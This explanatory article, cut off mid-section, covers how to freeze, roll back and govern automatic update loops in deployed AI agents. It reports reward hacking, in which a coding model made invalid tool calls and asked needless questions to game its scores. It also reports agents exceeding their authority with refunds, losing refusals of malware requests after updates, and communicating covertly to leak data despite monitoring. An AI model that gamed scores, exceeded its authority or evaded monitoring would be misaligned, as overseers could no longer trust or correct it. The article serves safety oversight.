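# Freezing the automatic updates of deployed AI agents after an incident, and governing continuous model updates

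## How deployed agents change after release

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies run agents to answer customers, write code and search internal documents. Some agents stay the same after release until an engineer edits them. Others change through use in an automatic update loop, in which software gathers evidence of how the agent is doing, revises the agent based on that evidence and puts the revision into service, without a person writing the change.

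Loops of this kind complicate the response to an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly does so, or acts outside what its operators authorised. Repairing the visible fault may not be enough, because the loop that produced it is still running and can produce it again. Operators can respond with a freeze, an emergency measure that stops all lasting changes to the agent, whether or not it keeps working in the meantime. The ordinary governance of updates determines which changes may take effect, after which tests and with whose approval. Both depend on which parts of an agent can change.

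### The parts of an agent

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a software system whose behaviour comes from the model, the control code, the configuration and the tool interfaces together. Agent state is everything in that system that persists between runs and affects what the agent does next time. It includes a note the agent saved during a conversation with a customer, but not a half-finished conversation that disappears when the customer closes the window.

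In an invented example, an online shop uses a customer-service agent to handle returns and refunds. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that supplies the language model is the provider.

The system prompt, the text that the model reads before every conversation, is the easiest part of the shop's agent to inspect. It sets the tone, states the returns policy and lists the cases that a human colleague must take over. Anyone at the shop can read it in five minutes and compare it with last month's version. The agent's memory is harder to inspect. It holds notes that the agent saves in one conversation and looks up in another, such as a warning that a certain courier scans parcels late. Each note is plain text, but a busy agent may hold thousands, and a note affects the agent only when the software retrieves it. Many agents also keep skills,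 which are written procedures for recurring jobs, in much the same form.

Tools are the programs that the model can call, here an order lookup and a payment function. Workflow code (engineers often say "harness") sets the order of steps, how often the agent retries and whether a large refund waits for a person. A programmer can read tools and workflow code line by line, but it is harder to predict how a small edit will affect every sort of conversation. The weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that training has set, are the hardest to understand. Nobody can find the refund policy by reading them, so in practice people learn what a change in the weights has done by running the model and watching.

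Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, sort the same parts into three layers. They write the state of an agent at update round $t$ as $\mathcal{A}_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is assets (memory, skills, tools and the context that the model reads), $H_t$ is architecture (workflow code and, where several agents work together, the division of labour between them) and $\theta_t$ is the weights. Changes in deeper layers tend to affect more decisions and to be harder to trace and undo. Somebody can find and delete a bad note that misleads the agent, but undoing a bad round of training means restoring an earlier copy of the weights, which also removes every good change made to them since.

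Zhou and colleagues catalogue fourteen coding products, nearly all of which keep memories or skills from one session to the next. Three have documented lasting changes to their architecture, though one of these is counted partly because of features its maker has only announced. No maker publicly documents updating a product's weights in response to a particular customer's code. Weight updates are also a minority in the research literature, where they are the main change in 14 of the 108 methods in the survey.

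### From evidence to a lasting change

An automatic update loop goes through the same four steps whichever part of the agent it alters. It collects signals from use, proposes an update, puts the update through a gate and applies it if it passes.

*AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, design advice from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, gives a fairly full list of feedback signals. It covers automated quality scores, users' ratings and comments, user behavior (abandoning a task, asking for a human or trying again) and business results such as resolution time. AWS also recommends linking every signal to the version of the agent that produced it. Without that link, nobody can tell whether an update caused a later fall in customer satisfaction. Reports that the agent did something dangerous should, under the same advice, go straight to a queue for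 immediate review, while milder complaints are reviewed in batches.

Most of these signals stand in for something harder to measure. The shop uses closed cases as a measure of customer satisfaction, but a case can be closed while the customer is still unhappy. Coding agents have firmer evidence, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, but a program can pass and still not do what the developer wanted. Zhou and colleagues found that 99 of their 108 methods learn from the outcome of running code and only 5 from human judgements such as code review. Coding agents therefore learn what the developer wanted mostly through what the tests check.

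Software uses the evidence to propose a specific change, the candidate update. Often another language model reads logs and drafts a reworded instruction or a new note. If the update changes the model's weights, a training run produces the candidate. Errors enter easily at this step. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, the workflow code gained lasting rules based on failures that had never happened in 15 of 60 runs.

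The gate is the test or approval that a candidate must pass before it takes effect. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the gate and the application of the update. With $g_t$ for the verdict of the gate, it comes to this:

$$
g_t = \mathrm{Gate}(\hat{u}_t;\, v_t, p_t, \rho_t)
$$

$$
z_{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
\mathrm{Apply}(z_t, \hat{u}_t) & \text{if } g_t = 1,\\
z_t & \text{if } g_t \neq 1.
\end{cases}
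$$

Suppose the loop at the shop has drafted a note that tells the agent to offer a replacement before a refund. The agent's persistent state at round $t$, before any update, is $z_t$, and the note is the candidate, $\hat{u}_t$. The gate checks the candidate using three other inputs. The validation evidence, $v_t$, might be the agent's results on a few hundred old conversations with the note added. Provenance and authority, $p_t$, cover which conversations the note came from and who has the right to admit it. The permitted scope, $\rho_t$, is the range of users or tasks that the note may affect, such as one customer, the shop's French site, or everybody. If the gate returns 1, the function Apply writes the note into the state to produce $z_{t+1}$. Otherwise, the state carries over unchanged.

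This version of the formula covers assets and architecture. A more general equation earlier in the survey has the same form but also covers the weights. In both, the agent adopts the new configuration if the candidate passes and keeps the current one if it fails.

Approving an update involves several decisions. A note can be accurate but based on one unusual customer, or well supported but wrong for the French site, where the law on returns differs. Zhou and colleagues criticize products for often treating these decisions as one, and they recommend stricter approval requirements for updates that could do more damage if wrong. A fact about one code repository may pass quickly if the software checks it again before each use, whereas a change to workflow code needs a way to undo it and tests on tasks that weren't used to produce it. Approval can come from an automatic check, a user's click,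 a company policy or some mixture, though who should have the power to approve updates is a separate question.

The four steps also need not follow one another closely. Zhou and colleagues separate the moment when evidence appears from the moments of proposal, adoption and first reuse:

$$t_{\text{observe}} \le t_{\text{propose}} \le t_{\text{adopt}} \le t_{\text{reuse}}$$

All four can happen within a minute or weeks apart. So when an incident comes to light, the loop may have proposed candidates that it has not yet adopted, and memory may contain notes that no conversation has yet retrieved.

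### Prompts and notes

The kind of update loop that looks least drastic changes an agent's instructions and settings but leaves the model's weights fixed. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents as Agentforce, describes such a loop in *Toward Self-Improving Agents*. The agent's owners first define what counts as better (accuracy, speed, cost or some business target) and what must never happen, such as a breach of policy. Software then measures the agent's current performance, looks for the causes of failures, edits part of the configuration and tests the edited agent in simulated conversations. It keeps the edit only if the scores improve within the owners' limits, then repeats the process. In the simplest variant, greedy search, it accepts the first improvement it finds.

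The loop takes production traffic and a definition of success and produces a new prompt, tool setting, retrieval method or order of steps. Salesforce gives no standard interval between releases but says that a failed experiment takes seconds, compared with days for a retraining run. Each accepted fix also becomes a regression test, which checks that later changes have not brought the old fault back. Customers can require human approval at any stage. Salesforce thinks this is workable for one or two agents but expects companies with ten to a hundred to let the loop run with less supervision. Salesforce has a product to sell, and it gives no measurements to support its illustration of two teams whose agents drift apart over three months.

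Salesforce acknowledges that the weak point is the definition of success. If the evaluator counts closed cases instead of resolved ones, the loop may settle on shorter, less helpful answers because they close cases faster, which raises the score but leaves customers worse off. If engineers edited the agent by hand, somebody would have had to write that change and might have decided against it. The loop can make the change permanent without anyone having intended it.

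Loops that write memories and skills work on a shorter cycle. They turn the agent's own transcripts, including its failures and any corrections from the user, into a stored note or procedure. In Reflexion, an early research system of this type, the agent writes itself a comment after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again, so the change takes effect within the same task. Other methods make the change only after the task is over and the final result is known.

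Commercial products differ considerably in when an agent's memories are checked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes about a repository without asking, and the user can read and edit them afterwards. Google's Gemini CLI drafts notes and skills from past sessions but applies them only after the user approves. GitHub Copilot stores each fact with a citation of the code it came from, checks the fact against the current code before relying on it, and retires facts that go unused. According to Zhou and colleagues, who describe all three products, storing memories is easier than maintaining them, because notes accumulate and contradict one another, and skills outlast the software they were written for. CTIM-Rover, a research system, added memories from earlier tasks to an existing coding agent and did no better than the agent without them. Its developers suspect that irrelevant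 memories distracted it.

### Retraining on logged failures

Changing a model's weights takes more infrastructure, and the traditional method is slow. A team logs failures for weeks or months, turns them into training examples, and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small, specific set of data. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at the chip maker NVIDIA in detail.

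The agent NVInfo AI answers questions from NVIDIA's staff of more than 30,000. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for company policies and public holidays. Further steps rephrase the question, search the documents and write an answer with citations. In the first three months after release, the team collected 495 answers that users had marked with a thumbs-down. That is about 2% of the traffic, based on the team's baseline of roughly 2,000 distinct queries a week, so most users left no thumbs-down, whether or not they were satisfied.

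The team then looked for the causes of the 495 complaints. In 26 of them (5.25%), the router had picked the wrong component. For example, it sent a question about how many vacation days NVIDIA's Canadian staff get to the holiday calendar instead of company policies. Extrapolating from 250 of the cases, the team estimated that rephrasing errors made up 3.2% of the total. One such error changed "RESS planning team" (RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services) to "Resource Planning team". More than nine in ten complaints fell into neither group.

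For routing, the team replaced a general model of 70 billion parameters with a fine-tuned one of 8 billion. Shukla and colleagues report 96% accuracy for the small model and a 70% cut in response time. They describe the accuracy as maintained, so the change improved speed and cost more than correctness. For rephrasing, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and cut response time by 40%. The team measured that accuracy gain on a synthetic dataset of 5,000 examples, generated from the mistaken queries it had analysed by hand, so the result does not show how many fewer mistakes NVIDIA's staff met in daily use.

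The NVIDIA loop can barely be called automatic. Training produced the new weights, but in every round people were closely involved: they read the complaints, decided which two faults were worth fixing and built the training data. Freezing the loop is therefore hardly a technical problem, because the team can simply not start the next round.

### Reinforcement learning on live users

Weights can also change within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, retrains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do with it. The company uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model's weights so that behaviour that earned higher scores becomes more likely. Developers of coding models normally do this in simulated programming environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), which Cursor published on 26 March, explains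 that simulations imitate the user's computer quite well but imitate the user badly, a problem that training on real users avoids. Cursor had already tried the approach on Tab, its model for suggesting the programmer's next edit, which by Cursor's count handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab displays a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough, and Cursor uses the record of which suggestions users accept or reject to improve the model.

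Each update cycle for Composer begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' reactions into scores, and a training step uses these to adjust all the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Because the new checkpoint may be worse in ways nobody foresaw, Cursor runs it through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor says it can ship a new version "as often as every five hours", which would allow four or five a day, but how often it actually does so is less clear.

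Fast releases matter because reinforcement learning (RL) works best on-policy, meaning that the data come from the same version of the model that is being trained. A longer release cycle leaves training with older data, which makes it more likely to push some behaviour past the point where it still helps. A gate that took a week would therefore undermine the method.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor does not publish the sample sizes or margins of error.

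Jackson and colleagues report two faults that are more useful for the question of control. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which training favours behaviour that scores well but is not what the designers wanted. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and the training pipeline at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call, and training taught it to do so. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The second fault was harder to spot. Part of the score depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions when it should have attempted a risky edit. Asking is often right, but nothing in the scoring discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing would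 have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed through monitoring and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulation does. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas a user who needs working code will object. The argument has some merit, but it depends on their proviso that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either of their cases. They also credit monitoring, not the evaluations before release, with catching the drop in editing. A model that asks unnecessary questions may well pass every test for broken code.

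Cursor's practice is consistent with the finding that no product adapts its weights to a particular customer's code, because Cursor trains on data pooled across many users, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a separate practice. They add that such training follows a release cycle, though they may have had a cycle longer than five hours in mind. Changes to the deeper parts of an agent are not necessarily slower. Cursor's model weights, the part of the agent that is hardest to inspect, may change several times a day, while a prompt may go unedited for months.

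### Changing the running agent or releasing a tested version

An agent can adopt an update while it is running, without testing it first, or its operators can test the update on a separate copy before releasing it. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* firmly recommends testing first, mainly because a bad automatic update reaches every production copy of the agent at once. It acknowledges that self-modification at runtime is appealing because feedback arrives sooner, but warns that this feedback is noisy and can push the agent into worse behaviour.

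AWS recommends evaluating agents periodically against examples of good behaviour. When the evaluations show a systematic decline, the operators search for better prompts offline, compare the alternatives on benchmarks and deploy the best one through a staged release. A small share of users or tasks gets the new version first, and the share grows only while the measurements stay acceptable. In its advice on feedback, AWS also claims that agents that improve with use outperform agents frozen at deployment. It gives no figures for that claim or for the danger of runtime changes, and it sells the evaluation service it recommends, so the only support for its advice is its reasoning.

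The reasoning holds best for state that all copies of the agent share. If the shop's loop rewrites the one system prompt behind every conversation, a mistake reaches all of them almost immediately. A staged release seems unnecessary for a note that only one customer's conversations can retrieve, such as the fact that Mrs Okafor prefers email. The scope term $\rho_t$ in the formula distinguishes these cases. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, which is consistent with AWS's approach, although the test has to fit into a five-hour cycle. Whether such tests catch a loss of safety as well as a loss of skill is a separate problem.

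Careful release can leave more than one version of an agent live at once, which matters when something goes wrong. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its research agent, which runs long searches through several cooperating agents. Because an update could arrive while agents were partway through a job, Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually. During such a changeover, "the current version" could refer to either one, so anyone who orders a freeze on updates has to specify which version they mean.

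### Freeze, rollback and shutdown

Suppose the shop's loop revises the agent every night and scores it by cases closed. On Monday night it adds a note to memory telling the agent to refund any customer who complains twice, without waiting for the goods to come back. Cases close faster. On Thursday an accountant notices that the agent has paid refunds it had no authority to pay, for parcels that were never returned. The shop has three ways to intervene.

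If the shop freezes the agent, the agent keeps answering customers in the state it had on Thursday. The loop stops adding notes and changing the prompt, so $z_{t+1} = z_t$ whatever the candidate. The shop can now investigate an agent that isn't changing, and no further update can make things worse. But Monday's note is still in memory, and the agent will keep paying out because of it.

A rollback puts an earlier version of the agent, or of part of it, back into use. The shop could restore the whole agent as it was on Monday afternoon, so that $z_{t+1} = z_k$ for some earlier round $k$, and lose any useful notes the loop has added since. Or it could delete only the bad note, but that may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rollback must also restore whatever the software derived from the bad item, such as search indexes and saved presets. They also cite evidence that removing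 the original harmful skills may recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills have already inherited their errors. A rollback by itself also leaves the loop running. Because the same transcripts and mistaken target are still there on Thursday night, the loop may write the note again in slightly different words by Friday morning.

In a shutdown, the agent stops serving customers and human staff take over the queue. This immediately ends the wrongful refunds, along with all the agent's useful work. The shutdown itself doesn't change the agent's state, so Monday's note is still there when the shop switches the agent back on. The update loop may well run as a separate program, in which case it can keep processing old transcripts and revising the agent during the shutdown.

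To deal with the refunds, the shop needs to take the payment tool away or shut the agent down for an hour, roll the agent back to Monday afternoon, and freeze the loop before the next nightly run. The order matters because a rollback is itself a lasting change to the agent's state, so a freeze that blocked every change would also block the repair. The shop also rents its model from a provider, which can replace the weights during the freeze unless the shop has asked for a pinned version, meaning a fixed and identified version that stays in use until someone deliberately changes it.

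## How automatic updating can make an agent less safe

The refund note in the shop example caused harm without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of failure misevolution, in which an agent's own updates change its behaviour in unintended ways, with undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in updates to weights, memory, tools and workflow code, mostly by comparing how an agent handled dangerous requests before and after a series of updates.

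### Better at the task, worse at refusing

A model can lose safe behaviour while it trains on harmless material. In a training method called Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and earns a reward when its code gives the right answer. Shao and colleagues tested versions of the open model Qwen2.5 from before and after this training on harmful requests from standard test sets, including HarmBench. Every model gave fewer safe answers after the training. The team also ran the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually, so a reviewer would have had no obvious point at which to object.

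Absolute Zero produces models rather than agents, and some of them started as base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. These had fewer safeguards to lose than a commercial product. SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses its practice tasks from its recent failures, is closer to a deployed agent. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training on these tasks, but did neither afterwards.

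Updates to workflow code had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues started with an agent whose workflow was a single step, in which the model wrote an answer. They then ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, for 20 rounds to raise the agent's score on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. In the highest-scoring workflow, the model wrote three answers and a final step chose among them. The team tested the agent before and after the search on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs. The share of requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

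The final step favored the most detailed answer, a sensible rule for programming exercises that becomes dangerous when someone requests malware. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Nothing in the workflow looked suspicious. But this agent was already bad at refusing harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a well-guarded agent would behave.

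The memory experiment started with a much safer agent. SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on 50 bug-fixing problems. The model's weights never changed. When the team added the resulting notes to the prompt and sent the 160 malware requests, refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and successful harmful requests rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). The other 40 presumably received the judging scale's intermediate grades for irrelevant or incomplete code.

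How much of that fall did the memories cause? Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of research on systems that improve themselves, recommend comparing an updating agent with a copy whose updates are frozen. For a safety measure $g$, the effect of updating over the next $h$ rounds is

$$
\Gamma_{t,h}[g] = \mathbb{E}\left[g\left(Z^{\text{updating}}_{t+h}\right) - g\left(Z^{\text{frozen}}_{t+h}\right)\right].
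$$

Here $Z$ is the agent together with its environment, its evaluator and the program that proposes updates, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated runs. The two copies should start alike and differ only in the kind of updating under study.

The bug-fixing experiment doesn't quite meet that standard. Before the updates, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included an instruction to learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies, so some of the fall may come from that instruction or from the longer prompt. A third run, with the instruction and neutral text in place of the memories, would have helped to separate these causes.

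### Copying what worked before

Memory can also mislead an agent about ordinary requests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model six past experiences, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. The customer-service prompt also listed each action's success rate, with success defined as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. On average, the models made unsafe choices 71.8% of the time with memory and 0% of the time without it. GPT-5 did best of the seven models and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a user with a gunshot wound and advised them to breathe deeply, because earlier patients had responded well to that.

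The researchers wrote these experiences by hand, so the results show how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself. To study that, the team simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent's memory grew from its own conversations, and ran the same kind of check every ten rounds with ten test queries. The agent behaved steadily until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings.

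This is almost the same problem as the shop's, but it appeared suddenly, unlike the slow decline in the weights. The ratings, though, came from another language model playing the customer. The rating prompt printed in the paper's appendix, written for a sales conversation about a drone, gives a high score only if the agent lies about what the drone can do. Real customers rarely reward only lies, although they do tend to favour an agent that gives refunds.

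Agents also carry old solutions into new settings when they reuse saved tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive into a folder, which is harmless, and the agent could save the program it wrote. The second was to unpack an archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite part of the operating system. Across eight models, 65.5% of runs on the later tasks were unsafe, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction presents the 76% as a figure for leading models in general.) The saved tool was faulty in about half of the unsafe runs. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, usually by skipping a necessary check.

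Those figures have no baseline. The same models might have written equally unsafe code from scratch, in which case saving tools would add little risk. The added risk is easier to see in a case the team built by hand, in which an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

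### How far the repairs worked

Most of the repairs that Shao and colleagues tried were a sentence or two in a prompt. They told agents with memories to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently. For the step that chose among three answers, the prompt said to pay attention to safety. The table gives the results.

| What changed | Measure | Before updating | After updating | After repair |
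|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory from bug fixing | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory from bug fixing | Malware requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow code | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow code | Malware requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Record of past successes | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The new instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. For weights, an extra round of safety training was not much more effective. It raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. For tools that agents write themselves, the team proposes an automatic vulnerability scan and a second check when a tool is reused, but did not test either.

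The biggest improvement came in an experiment that did involve an attacker. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the projects, and 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess each project's safety and refuse the unsafe ones. Perhaps an instruction helps more when it names a specific danger, though the tests are too different for a firm comparison. An operator who adds a warning to a prompt should not assume the agent is now as safe as its earlier version.

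### An optimiser that stopped finding patients

An update loop can also undo its own progress. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, using Pythia, software that rewrites prompts automatically. The task was to read a clinical note and decide whether it recorded a given symptom. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog (trouble with memory and concentration that can follow Covid) in 3%. Pythia developed its prompts on half of a set of 400 notes labelled by clinicians, and the team kept the other half for validation.

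Pythia began with a prompt that contained only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, the model Llama 3.1 70B classified the notes, wrote an explanation of each relevant mistake and used the explanations to revise the prompt. Pythia steered by two measures:

$$
\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.
$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the prompt finds, $TP/(TP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of true positives and $FN$ the number of missed cases. Specificity is the share of notes without the symptom that the prompt does not flag, $TN/(TN+FP)$, where $TN$ is the number of true negatives and $FP$ the number of false alarms. When one measure fell short of its target, the next revision was meant to raise it.

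Pythia's revisions kept overshooting. It tightened the prompt to reduce false alarms, which caused it to miss real cases. When it loosened the prompt to find them again, the false alarms returned. For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0, and in rounds 3 and 6 the prompt identified no cases. Accuracy was still 95% to 97% because nearly all the notes were negative. At a rate of 3%, only about six of the 200 validation notes would have recorded brain fog, so a small change in the prompt's wording could affect all of them.

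Cagan and colleagues summarise the outcome with F1, a score that rises as a classifier finds more real cases and falls as it raises more false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that finds no cases. Between the first round and the last, F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that performance declines more for rarer symptoms. Brain fog had the largest swings, but shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its score, while chest pain lost only 17%.

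The team added a guiding agent to steady the process. It paused the optimisation when results failed to improve and redirected Pythia to another approach. This reduced the swings on the development notes, but the best brain-fog prompt scored 0.47 on those notes and 0.00 on the validation notes, because Pythia had fitted the prompt to the handful of cases available to it.

A simpler remedy, the selector agent, worked better. It let all seven rounds finish, then chose the version with the best development score. That version beat a list of expert search terms on brain fog (0.25 against 0.058) and chest pain (0.72 against 0.67), but scored slightly lower on shortness of breath (0.75 against 0.79). For all three symptoms, however, the selector chose the version from round 1, which meant discarding every later update. For brain fog, the prompt from round 2 would have scored higher, at 0.44.

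CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a plain-language account from the research group at the hospital, recommends letting such a process run and then picking the best outcome. That is reasonable when the experiments happen offline and a useless prompt reaches no patient. But if an agent adopts each version while in service, its users get the bad versions before anyone can pick the best one. CLAI also writes that the guiding agent intensified the oscillations, whereas the paper reports that it reduced them on the development notes and made the overfitting worse.

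Another possible remedy is to score stability as well as accuracy. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* describes a loop that aims for answers that are accurate and stay the same when someone rewords the prompt. On three tasks with patient records, this reduced the number of answers that flipped. Accuracy alone did not guarantee stability. The experiment tested rewording, not a long run of automatic updates, so it is unclear whether the method would have prevented Pythia's swings.

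### How acceptable updates become a dangerous agent

Most of these failures begin with a score that leaves something out, so the loop keeps changes that it should reject. Gong and colleagues offer a way to measure how much risk the choice itself adds:

$$
\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k.
$$

For each candidate $k$, $r_k$ is the rate of harmful actions if the agent adopts it, $q_k$ is its share of the proposals and $p_k$ is its share after selection. Suppose the shop's loop drafts two notes equally often, and one leads to harmful actions in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. Choosing between them at random would give an average rate of 20%. If the loop always picks the riskier note because it closes more cases, the rate is 30%, so selection has added ten percentage points. The shop can calculate this increase only if it also keeps and tests the rejected notes.

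Scores can reward the wrong behaviour in a commercial product. Cursor's coding model, for example, asked unnecessary questions to avoid penalties for bad edits. The damage may also spread beyond the rewarded behaviour. Gong and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning experiments in which models that learned to cheat on their scores later misbehaved more widely.

A good score can then turn a single event into a general rule. Say the shop's agent refunds a customer whose parcel is lost and gets a high rating. The loop saves the lesson that refunds settle complaints, but leaves out the lost parcel. Next week the agent retrieves the note for someone who has changed their mind, pays out and gets another high rating, which looks like more evidence for the rule. Gong and colleagues describe the same process in a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. If somebody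 later trains a model on the resulting work, that model may keep using the shortcut even after an engineer deletes the skill.

Small losses can build up because a gate normally compares a candidate with the version now in use. Imagine that the shop's gate ignores any fall in correct refusals of up to half a percentage point, on the grounds that the tests are noisy. Forty updates could then cost 20 points, and every one of them would pass. In symbols, with $r_t$ for the agent's measured risk after $t$ updates,

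$$
r_n - r_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(r_{t+1} - r_t).
$$

An agent can become much less safe over many automatic updates, even if the loss from each one is too small to worry anyone. Comparing the current version with the original would reveal the total loss, provided the test and its scoring stay the same. If the evaluator changes along with the agent, the scores can hold steady while the agent gets worse.

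Updates that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. A note that encourages quick refunds does limited harm while a person approves each payment. A change to workflow code that drops the approval for small payments may look fine in tests without the note. With both updates, the agent pays small refunds quickly and nobody checks them. Gong and colleagues list it as an open problem which safety properties survive a long series of mixed updates.

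### Later studies and contrary results

Research in 2026 has mostly applied the idea to other systems. The survey by Gong and colleagues describes TAME, which examines how memory goes wrong when one model acts and another gives it feedback, and EAL-Bench, which links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. It also describes an experiment in which agents with fixed weights worked out covert ways to communicate after repeated feedback on their tasks, and leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. The survey gives no figures for these studies and does not describe any of them as a repeat of the original misevolution tests. The fall from 99.4% to 54.4% therefore still comes from tests of one agent, one model and one set of requests.

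Some results are much milder. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines systems that write and revise their own skills. In one set of its results, five of them had attack success rates of roughly 0 to 3%, far below the 20.6% for SE-Agent, though the tests differ too much to rank the systems. Updating also sometimes did no harm at Massachusetts General Hospital. The sixth prompt for shortness of breath scored 0.76 on validation, slightly better than the first, before the seventh dropped to 0.41.

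Gong and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a bad result after an update. Testers may discover a fault that existed before the update, and an agent may cause more incidents because more people use it. A loss of performance also does not always make a system less safe. The hospital experiment is mainly evidence of lost performance, but a classifier that finds no patients would become a safety problem if doctors relied on it for screening.

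### From laboratory agents to products

None of these experiments measured a commercial agent in everyday use. The memory results are probably the most relevant to products, since nearly all the coding products that Zhou and colleagues surveyed keep memories or skills between sessions. The results for weights are more relevant to companies that retrain a shared model on users' data, as Cursor does, than to an individual customer's agent.

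Commercial agents may also have protections that the laboratory versions lacked, such as filters on requests and limits on what their tools can do. AFlow chose its workflow by its score on programming exercises and didn't separately test whether the agent still refused to write malware. Products often check updates in some way, but the check may not detect this problem. Accurate notes about fixing bugs could pass GitHub Copilot's check against the current code, or be approved by a Gemini CLI user, and still make the agent more likely to write malware.

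The exact rates are even harder to generalize. The best-known models in these tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and their successors may be better or worse at ignoring a misleading memory. A shop's agent will also receive few requests for malware, so the shop can't reliably estimate how many incidents to expect from a 45-point fall in refusals. Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings.

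There is less evidence from real products, but it also suggests that commercial developers can reward the wrong behaviour and find out only after release. This happened with Cursor's model and with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. In both cases, engineers had designed the training and could step in. To check what an automatic loop is doing to its own agent, an organisation can use the comparison from the survey, keeping a frozen copy and giving both versions the same safety tests at regular intervals to see whether their results diverge.

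## Why updates are stopped when an incident is found

When the shop's accountant finds the wrongful refunds on Thursday, the update loop is due to run again that night. Another run could overwrite the evidence, make wrongful refunds more likely, hide the fault or introduce a second one. It could also make a useful correction, so stopping it has a downside. Whoever decides will probably not know yet what caused the refunds.

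### Keeping the version that failed

Investigators of a software fault usually start by reproducing it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want every incident report to name the exact model and system version, because nobody can reconstruct the incident without them. For serious incidents, they also want investigators to be able to run that version in its original software environment. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, gives a typical engineer's complaint: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday."

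A fast loop makes the search harder. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. If one version contains a fault and somebody finds it seven days later, the number of later versions could be

$$
\left\lfloor \frac{7 \times 24}{5} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 33.6 \rfloor = 33.
$$

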